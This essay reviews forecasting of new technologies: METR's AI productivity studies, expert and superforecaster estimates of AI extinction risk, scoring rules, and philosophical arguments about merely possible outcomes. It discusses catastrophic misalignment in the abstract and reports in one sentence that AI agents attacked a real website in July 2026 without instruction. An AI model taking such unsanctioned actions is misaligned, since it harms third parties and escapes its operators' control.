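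Asking people directly avoids this problem but again relies on their own estimates. In METR's survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

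More recent evidence suggests large gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, compared two of Anthropic's models by giving participants eight hours to work on the same programming problem. People using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to an older AI model, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. However, the pilot tested only one task.

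METR also spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

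The slowdown measured in the early 2025 trial is now a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. The promised speedup did not happen with the tools and developers in that trial, but within about a year and a half a similar promise looked broadly right. The trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge their own speed, since the developers' estimates were off by almost 40 percentage points even after they had done the work.

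### Early forecasts about the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared predictions about the telephone from 1876 onwards with what happened. Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors in 1878 that cables would connect homes, shops and offices through a central exchange, and that lines would eventually join different cities. A year later William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys.

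Pool found that the best forecasters understood both the technology and its market. Many of them worked for the telephone companies, so they were in a position to make their forecasts come true. He found social effects much harder to classify. The telephone helped businesses move out of crowded city centres, but it also made skyscrapers practical, because messengers could not have carried all the messages in and out of them. People who predicted that cities would spread out could therefore claim to have been right, as could those who predicted denser cities.

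Pool's work is more useful for comparing forecasters of one technology than for estimating how often promises come true. The telephone's early enthusiasts look wise because it succeeded, and the same study of a failed invention would favour the sceptics.

### Why there is no single base rate

We can't calculate what share of early warnings came true, because nobody has a full list of them. People remember asbestos because it killed so many, and thalidomide because the victims were children. Few remember the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, which is one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. Early promises are also hard to count, because a product that never worked usually disappears along with its advertising.

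Some warnings also prevent the harm they predict. In the late 1970s, scientists found that nitrites in cured meat could form substances that cause cancer. In 1978, US officials required producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of these substances, according to Hansen and Tickner. Critics later called the affair one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. But if bacon then caused fewer cancers than feared, that could be because the warning was wrong or because producers had acted on it.

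The year 2000 computer problem is a more disputed case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Programmers who had made the repairs said this showed that the repairs had worked. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less and also had few failures.

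The comparison with Italy is the best evidence for the sceptics, but it isn't conclusive. Countries that made few repairs themselves still benefited from corrected software bought abroad, and some of them relied less on old computer systems. Some of the predicted errors certainly happened: a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because of a date fault that nobody had fixed. Most likely, the repairs prevented many errors in billing, records and payments, but the predictions of widespread power cuts and social breakdown were exaggerated.

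Other forecasts are never tested because the technology is abandoned. In 1971, the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner. The airliner's supporters had promised fast travel at a reasonable price, and its critics had warned of noise and damage to the atmosphere, but no fleet of these aircraft ever flew to test either forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester's data also leave out projects that planners rejected, because those projects have no outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

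### Using the narrower figures

A base rate from one of these studies is useful for a new case that could plausibly have been in the study's sample. If planners forecast that a railway will cost £1 billion and carry 10 million passengers in its first year, the record for railways suggests about £1.4 billion and 6.6 million passengers. Anyone who expects this railway to do better should be able to explain what its planners have done differently. A patient deciding whether to join a large cancer trial should not assume that the new drug is probably better.

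The same figures are little help in judging a technology with no close relatives. An analyst could classify an advanced AI system as software, a large capital project or a hazardous industrial product, and would get a different base rate each time. The studies do suggest that sponsors' cost forecasts usually need raising and their forecasts of use need lowering, and that users' reports of time saved deserve little weight until someone has timed the work. A long list of past scares or disasters is also weak evidence about the next warning unless its compiler can explain how they chose the cases.

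Researchers could avoid much of the selection problem by recording warnings and promises before anyone knows the outcome. METR did this when it collected forecasts before its 2025 trial, and forecasting tournaments do it for many questions at once. The records would still need to note who acted on each warning, because otherwise a prevented harm would look the same as one that was never going to happen.

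## Can unprecedented outcomes be given useful probabilities?

Some of the worst outcomes predicted for new technologies have never happened, so nobody can count how often they occur. The most disputed example is human extinction caused by AI. Many people in AI policy give a personal estimate of its probability, called their "p(doom)". Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because hers was only 15%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported growing interest in these estimates after a warning from Anthropic that September.

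Probability estimates for unprecedented outcomes can show where people disagree and whether their beliefs are consistent, but we have much less reason to think any one estimate is accurate. Accuracy matters because a government that believed the risk of extinction was 10% would probably put reducing it ahead of almost everything else.

### The case against using them

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government must give people a good reason for restricting what they may do, and that a forecaster's hunch is not good enough. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as help for private companies.

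A forecaster can support a probability with a base rate. For extinction from AI, people have tried to derive one from the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, although none has ever destroyed a human civilisation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to very large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level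 system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". People might still reasonably trust a forecaster who has often been right about other things, so Narayanan and Kapoor also ask whether a track record could reveal who exaggerates small risks.

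### Could a track record expose exaggerated fears?

Two common rules score a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows it with the sign reversed, so a lower number is better under both rules.

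| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

Rare events usually don't happen, and when they don't, a forecaster who gave a probability of 1% scores almost as well as one who gave a probability of one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict two different sets of events. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They then ask how many forecasts each must make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average score. If ε is G's floor, here 0.01, the answer follows in five steps:

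1. G is wrong only about events whose true probability is below ε. These make up a share ε of all events.
2. On those events, G's average penalty is higher than F's by about ε/4 under the log score and ε²/3 under the Brier score.
3. Over all events, the gap is therefore about ε²/4 or ε³/3. With a 1% floor, that is 0.000025 or 0.00000033.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of roughly 0.1. The average of N scores therefore has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N).
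5. F's lead becomes visible only when this standard deviation is well below the gap, so N must grow as 1/gap². That means 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

A floor of 0.01 gives about 100 million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score. These order-of-magnitude figures leave out constant factors, and including them brings the totals closer to 2 billion and 2 trillion.

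The calculation is sound, but there are much better ways to detect G's exaggeration. Because F and G predict different events, most of the noise comes from luck on events that have nothing to do with small risks. If both predicted the same events, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Another test is to look only at the events to which G gave a 1% chance. If their real chance were one in a million, about 300 of them would probably pass without one happening, which by the rule of three would be good evidence that 1% was too high. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

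Such a check would still cover only ordinary rare events, such as bank failures, so G could be accurate about those and wrong about extinction by a factor of a thousand. No scoring rule can solve the more serious problem, which is the lack of comparable cases.

Another difficulty is that forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be scored because nobody would be left to do it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledges that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions. One partial solution is to reward people for predicting one another's forecasts, on the theory that careful people will converge on the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works where there is little evidence to converge on. They add that the published medians from one tournament could become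 the obvious answers to give in the next.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to improve these estimates ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They exchanged arguments over four stages and could earn money for persuading others. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

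| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

After months of discussion, a fairly worried expert's estimate for AI was still at least 100 times that of a fairly unworried superforecaster. The two groups were much closer on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so part of the disagreement probably reflects a general outlook on danger rather than beliefs about AI.

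*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that few participants changed their minds, and suggests that they looked for support for what they already believed, especially on distant questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

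The format may partly explain the disagreement. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. But people still disagreed in a smaller follow-up, in which the institute brought together 22 participants with opposing views to find out why they differed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

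The medians also depend on who took part and how the organisers asked. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for people used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect would matter when the dispute is over whether a risk is 3% or 0.38%.

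### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

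| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

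Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, so there is currently no evidence that more accurate forecasters are either more or less worried. With 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the check could have missed a weak relationship.

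If faster progress makes a disaster more likely, the superforecasters' errors on AI are still some reason to raise their very low estimates of extinction risk. But the errors don't settle the dispute, because the most and least worried participants mostly disagreed about what very capable AI would do, and test scores provide little evidence about that. The two groups had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators.

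### Forecasts from 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This is a broader category than extinction, so the results are not directly comparable with those of 2022. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

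| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two groups agreed more closely about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance and superforecasters a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters will be able to check predictions like this one much sooner, and other accidents and cyberattacks offer some precedent.

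Both groups have also come to expect more from AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compared forecasts made nine months apart, using a ten-level scale of a technology's importance. The average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

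AI models can now make such forecasts. In July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading models. In September the models' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% for the human experts. The individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' training text presumably includes much of the human debate, so their estimates are not independent evidence.

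Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to AI either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, but repeated underestimates suggest that their methods work less well for AI.

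### What the numbers can still do

Many forecasters reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, only vaguer ones. Two people may both call extinction from AI "unlikely" when one means 10% and the other means one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor use a number themselves when they describe Khan's 15% as about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%.

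Numbers also let other people check whether someone's beliefs fit together. Suppose that a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control within five years at 1%. If a system did escape, her estimate of extinction could rise to at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If she knows that she would in fact be far more worried than that, at least one of her two numbers is wrong. Nobody needs to know the true probabilities to find this out.

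Forecasters who publish numbers can also lose credibility when they are wrong, as the superforecasters have on AI progress. This is an advantage over pundits who say only that something "could" happen, a claim that is hard to prove wrong. But checking forecasts against results works best for questions that will be answered in the next few years, and we can't yet check whose view of 2100 is better.

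To decide whether to adopt a measure, a policymaker needs two probabilities, one with the measure and one without it, so even an accurate p(doom) is not enough. A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that the risk from an asteroid has a clear baseline, the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because developers have to make their systems controllable to some degree to sell them.

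Conditional forecasts, which ask "if X happens, how likely is Y?", are harder. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI models did significantly worse on them. The answers can also mislead. For example, governments might restrict AI mainly after a frightening accident, which would be a sign of danger. Catastrophe could then be more likely in futures with restrictions than in those without, even if the restrictions reduced the risk.

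Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of this. The reader agreed that policies should be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be worthwhile if it is high.

In a footnote to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to limit people's freedom. They therefore discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside the reasons they might underestimate it. For example, people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, which could bias their forecasts upward. Placing the burden of proof this way may be a good principle for a liberal government, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

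### Are some risks merely "speculative"?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also sort risks by the kind of uncertainty involved. They call a risk speculative when there is "epistemic uncertainty about whether or not the true risk is zero". Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the facts, and further observations or research could potentially resolve it. They contrast it with stochastic uncertainty, which comes from the unpredictability of future events.

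Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already on a path that would either hit or miss, and more measurements showed which. Nuclear war is not speculative by their definition, because more observations now would probably not reveal whether it will happen. They do classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative. In this scenario, an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, with disastrous results. The danger depends on assumptions about how AI systems will behave, and research could show whether those assumptions are true.

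The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, calls the distinction incoherent in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that someone with complete knowledge of the future would also put the risk of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%. It also notes that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

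The definition is about what people could learn through research, so the argument from complete knowledge does not refute it. Several countries have nuclear weapons ready to use, so the risk of nuclear war is clearly above zero, and further study is unlikely to change that. The disagreement among forecasters is a better objection, because it shows that a non-speculative risk can still have a very uncertain probability. YR4's risk was speculative, but the 2% estimate came from good measurements and well-tested physics, and a government could sensibly have used it. Whether a risk is speculative therefore doesn't determine whether its probability is reliable. The estimates for misalignment are weak because nobody has a good model of it, and they would be just as weak if everyone agreed that the risk was above zero.

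The AI Futures Project's other example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought: "growthers", who extended the rising curve of cases and expected a global disaster, and "base-raters", who thought very bad scenarios were unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. The AI Futures Project compares people who play down speculative risks to the base-raters.

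COVID-19 fit the definition of a speculative risk only briefly. In early January 2020 it was unclear how easily the virus passed between people, and observation could settle that. By March several countries had large outbreaks, so the risk was plainly above zero, and the remaining uncertainty depended largely on how people and governments would respond. A risk can thus stop being speculative within weeks, but waiting for that to happen can be harmful. If cases double every three days, there will be about 25 times as many after two weeks.

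The comparison with AI is limited, because the world had been through pandemics before and COVID-19 is a case in which the worried side was right. The AI Futures Project concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded. It says it is asking only that people not treat great uncertainty as certainty of safety. Doing so would be a mistake, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite make it, since they favour research and other precautions that would help whether or not the risk is real.

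### Ranges instead of single numbers

A middle position is to give a range of probabilities, which decision theorists call an imprecise probability. Someone might say the evidence supports anything from 0.12% to 20%, the figures from the two sides in the follow-up to the tournament. A range can be enough to settle a decision. Suppose a measure would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do £1 trillion of damage. The measure is worth taking if it costs less than half the original probability times £1 trillion.

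| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if the probability is above | Result for 0.12% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 0.02% | Worthwhile |
| £10 billion | 2% | Undecided |
| £200 billion | 40% | Not worthwhile |

The worried group and the sceptics could therefore agree about the cheapest and the most expensive measure without agreeing on the risk.

A range also shows how little a forecaster knows, which a single number does not. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different decisions if one has much better evidence behind it. A single number can also be misread. A forecaster might think that the risk lies somewhere between 0.001% and 10%, with each tenfold step equally likely. The median is then 0.1%, but the average is about 1.1% because the high values pull it up. Scoring rules reward the forecaster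 for reporting the average, which is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss, but a reader could easily take it for the forecaster's best guess.

The main drawback of using ranges is that policymakers need another rule for choosing in the cases in the middle row of the table. Many of the expensive and disputed measures will be in this row.

It is also unclear how to set the ends of the range. If they come from the spread of expert opinion, a bias the experts share will make the range too narrow, and one eccentric can make it very wide. A narrow statistical interval around a group's median is no substitute, because it shows how precisely the survey measured that median, and each member of the group may be far less certain.

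New evidence can make a range wider. If researchers found evidence that was ten times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, the range from 0.12% to 20% would become about 1.2% to 71%. A lower end of exactly zero would never move, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Anyone who wants to learn from evidence therefore has to choose a lower end above zero, which is another subjective number.

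Ranges are also harder to score. The Brier and log scores are calculated from a single probability, and a forecaster who says "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by publishing a single number for scoring and a range to show their confidence. They should explain the evidence behind both, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask of anyone whose forecasts might influence policy.

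## When does a merely possible outcome deserve weight?

People often claim that a new technology could cure a disease or start a war without estimating the probability, even as a range. Nobody can act on every such claim, because there is no limit to how many people can invent, but ignoring all of them would be reckless. In the 2000s philosophers debated which of these claims to take seriously, mostly in connection with nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules.

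### "If" and "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised a pattern of reasoning that he found throughout the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer begins with an "if" about a technology that might one day exist and goes on to a "then" that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating the technology as if it were already on its way. Nordmann gave several examples:

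- If engineers can connect brains directly to machines, then machines may read people's minds and threaten their privacy.
- If manufacturers can build products molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, then we must reorganise our economies for an age of abundance.
- If machines come to act more independently, then the criminal law must hold them responsible.
- If science can extend life indefinitely, then objecting to the research is tantamount to murder.

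The last example shows the mistake most clearly. If doctors could already stop ageing, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But someone who doubts the research today is not necessarily complicit in any deaths, because the research may never succeed.

Nordmann contrasted these cases with global warming. When people say that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if present trends continue, they are inviting others to check the trends and look for ways to change them, and nobody starts by discussing the ethics of living under water.

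Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed mind reading, they gave less attention to deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression but can also change a patient's mood. Nordmann did not measure how much attention each subject received, but Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) gives a reason to think that speculation did use up resources. From the early 1990s, the Human Genome Project funded research into the social consequences of genetics. This research was supposed to guide policy, but many philosophers apparently took the funding as an invitation to write about the distant future.

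Some of Nordmann's examples look weaker now than when he wrote. He scorned workshop minutes about devices that let paralysed people spell out words. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and the minutes included a forecast that similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023 a woman with motor neurone disease produced 62 words a minute through a brain implant at Stanford University, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but far from absurd. Nordmann's doubts about mind reading still stand, because the implant decodes her attempts to move her mouth, not her private thoughts.

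Nordmann called human-level machine intelligence within 50 years "incredible". In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real website without being instructed to, so responsibility for what a machine does is already a practical question. Nordmann was right that a mere possibility can't support an urgent conclusion, but the flaw in arguments that make this leap was poor evidence about which technologies would arrive.

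### In defence of speculation

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that nobody can tell which scenarios deserve attention without first thinking about some of them, and that avoiding speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance. In a passage that Hansson quotes, she added that some very unlikely events would be so bad that they are worth preparing for. Her example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth.

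Hansson answers that physicists could dismiss this fear because particles with at least as much energy constantly hit the Earth from space. This supports part of Roache's case, since someone had to take the fear seriously enough to look for that argument. But once physicists had found it, there was little reason to keep discussing the disaster. Ethicists can therefore examine a scenario briefly without making it a field of research.

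More recently, Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, have defended speculation for other purposes, such as testing a moral principle on an invented case or making a present injustice easier to see. For example, several writers have imagined how today's hospitals would use an artificial placenta, a device that could carry a pregnancy outside the body. One predicts that white women would have a choice about using it while doctors pressured black women into it, and uses this prediction to draw attention to unequal treatment in pregnancy care now. Speculation can also identify questions for later practical work. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which is mainly about computing, similarly argues that speculation can raise questions that people would otherwise not ask.

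Nordmann could accept most of this, since he had no objection to using imaginary technologies to reflect on human nature as long as nobody mistook the exercise for foresight. Johnson and Romanis also warn against assuming that a technology is bound to arrive. We can learn something about present hospitals by imagining an artificial placenta, even if nobody ever builds one. The hard cases are policy decisions, such as whether to ban or fund research on the device, because they depend on what the research might lead to.

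### Arguments from mere possibility

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, studied the arguments people use when deciding about a new technology before there is data from its use. A mere possibility argument draws a conclusion about what to do only from the fact that something might happen. It can be negative (we should not do A, because it can lead to something bad) or positive (we should do A, because it can lead to something good).

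It is sometimes reasonable to give weight to an outcome that is merely possible. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who holds a newly finished pistol to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to believe that the pistol is loaded, but he should still listen to a companion who says that it might be. He also gives up nothing of value by putting it down.

With most technologies, both going ahead and stopping could cause serious harm. For example, tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ could turn out to be toxic after many years of use. But they could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, so stopping the research could lead to deaths as well.

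A second difficulty is that people can invent a mere possibility argument against almost anything. Nearly any action, or failure to act, could start a quarrel that grows into a war. Hansson calls such a possibility unspecific and would leave it out of most decisions. He suggests identifying one by checking whether the same claim applies equally well to other future technologies.

### Hansson's five steps

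Hansson's 2005 paper offered two tests for these arguments. In 2011 he made them the third step of a longer procedure:

1. Search for possibilities that point in different directions. The ones already under discussion may be a biased selection, especially if only one side has money or passionate supporters.
2. Evaluate them scientifically. This may refute some of them and make others more specific.
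3. Apply the two symmetry tests described below.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. They deserve more weight if they are novel, if their effects have no clear limits in space or time, or if they would interfere with a complex system such as an ecosystem.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from several different futures, and look for a course of action that would be defensible in all of them. Hansson calls this hypothetical retrospection.

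The second step is sometimes enough. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would turn all the natural water on Earth into polywater and end life. Chemists soon showed that it did not exist.

In the symmetry tests, A is the technology, B is the feared outcome, and B′ is some other outcome.

Under the test of alternative effects, an argument against a technology because it might cause a certain harm fails if the technology might also bring a benefit that is no less plausible than the harm and at least as urgent to bring about as the harm is to prevent. For example, nanotechnology might lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour, but it might also lead to implants that give disabled people back control of their bodies.

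Under the test of alternative causes, the argument that a technology should be rejected because it might cause some harm fails if an outcome at least as urgent to prevent is at least as plausible without the technology. That outcome can be the same harm. For example, critics said that nanotechnology would create a "nano divide" between people who had it and people who did not. Hansson replies that any useful new technology is likely to create such a divide, including those that would be funded in place of nanotechnology.

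Both tests also apply to arguments for a technology. An argument from a hoped-for benefit fails the test of alternative effects if A could just as plausibly cause a harm that is at least as urgent to prevent. It fails the test of alternative causes if an equally valuable benefit is just as plausible without A. For instance, supporters of nanotechnology promised cheap desalination, but nobody had a credible outline of how to achieve it, so biotechnology seemed just as likely to provide it.

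The result of the second test depends on what would happen without A. If governments would otherwise spend the money on another expensive new technology, the nano divide is no reason to prefer that technology to nanotechnology. But if they would spend it on clean water for poor countries, inequality might well be lower without nanotechnology, and the objection would pass the test.

Failing a test also doesn't always reverse the conclusion. Hansson explains in a note that if B′ is exactly as urgent as B, the test removes the argument against A but does not show that A should go ahead.

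### The procedure applied to insect-sized robots

In 2001 the physicist Jürgen Altmann raised the possibility of military attacks with insect-sized flying robots. Hansson used this case to illustrate the test of alternative effects. It also illustrates the whole procedure well, because the main harm and the main benefit depended on the same machine, which did not yet exist.

The robots could gather intelligence as well as attack people. Rival states might be less likely to go to war if each could see what the other was doing. Governments could use the robots to find terrorists, though terrorists could use them too. Rescuers might send them into collapsed buildings, and the police might use them to spy on innocent people.

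**Scientific evaluation.** A honeybee weighs about a tenth of a gram. A robot of that size could carry very little explosive, and its battery would not last long. Bombing a city with such robots is therefore implausible, which narrows the critics' argument to attacks on individuals. The short battery life would also limit spying and rescue work.

**Alternative effects.** Preventing a war is at least as urgent as preventing attacks on individuals. Whether better intelligence makes war less likely is debatable, but Hansson points out that Altmann's argument relies on an equally debatable assumption, that better weapons make war more likely or more destructive. The warning therefore seems to fail the test as an argument about states. The version about terrorists is harder to rebut, because a single group with a few robots could do the harm, while the benefit requires governments to find most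 such groups. Hansson leaves open whether any version of the argument survives, but the one about terrorists seems to.

**Alternative causes.** Terrorists can already attack from the air with ordinary drones, so the possibility of an air attack does not count against insect-sized robots in particular, but the possibility of an attack that requires getting into a building unnoticed does. The benefit for surveillance is also smaller because governments already have satellites and can intercept phone calls. That leaves the harms and benefits of what a robot could do indoors without being seen.

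The robots would be fairly novel, but an attack would affect one place, end soon and not disturb an ecosystem, so they meet at most one of Hansson's three criteria for seriousness. Hansson also mentions the fear that self-replicating nanomachines will displace the human race, which would be serious on all three. Nobody knew whether such machines were feasible, but they would deserve much more attention than the robots unless scientific evaluation could rule them out.

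A complete ban would be hard to defend later if a foreign group built the robots anyway and the police had never learned how to detect them. Unrestricted sale would be hard to defend after an assassination that critics had described in advance. Controlling sales while allowing research that included methods of detection would be easier to defend in either case. The decision would be judged by whether it was reasonable given what people knew at the time, so defending it would not require good luck.

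Compromises nearly always look good in this last step, so the comparison has to include their drawbacks. If the sales controls were expensive and easy to evade, they would be difficult to defend too. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016) describes a more systematic version, robust decision analysis, in which analysts compare how each option performs across many possible futures. Nobody has the models needed to do this for the robots. The simpler procedure used here offers only an orderly way to argue, but it did replace a vague fear of tiny flying weapons with a narrower question about robots that enter buildings.

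### Matching one catastrophe with another

If an outcome is bad enough, it may seem to deserve weight however unlikely it is. In the seventeenth century, the French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued similarly that people should believe in God even if they think God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. The many-gods objection is that there might equally be a god who rewards only unbelievers, in which case the same reasoning supports unbelief.

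In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson objected to what he called the catastrophe principle, an extreme version of the precautionary principle that would require society to act against any activity that could possibly cause an environmental catastrophe. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay, quotes his reply that the possibility of a catastrophe can't compel us to adopt a remedy unless we also know that the remedy won't lead to one.

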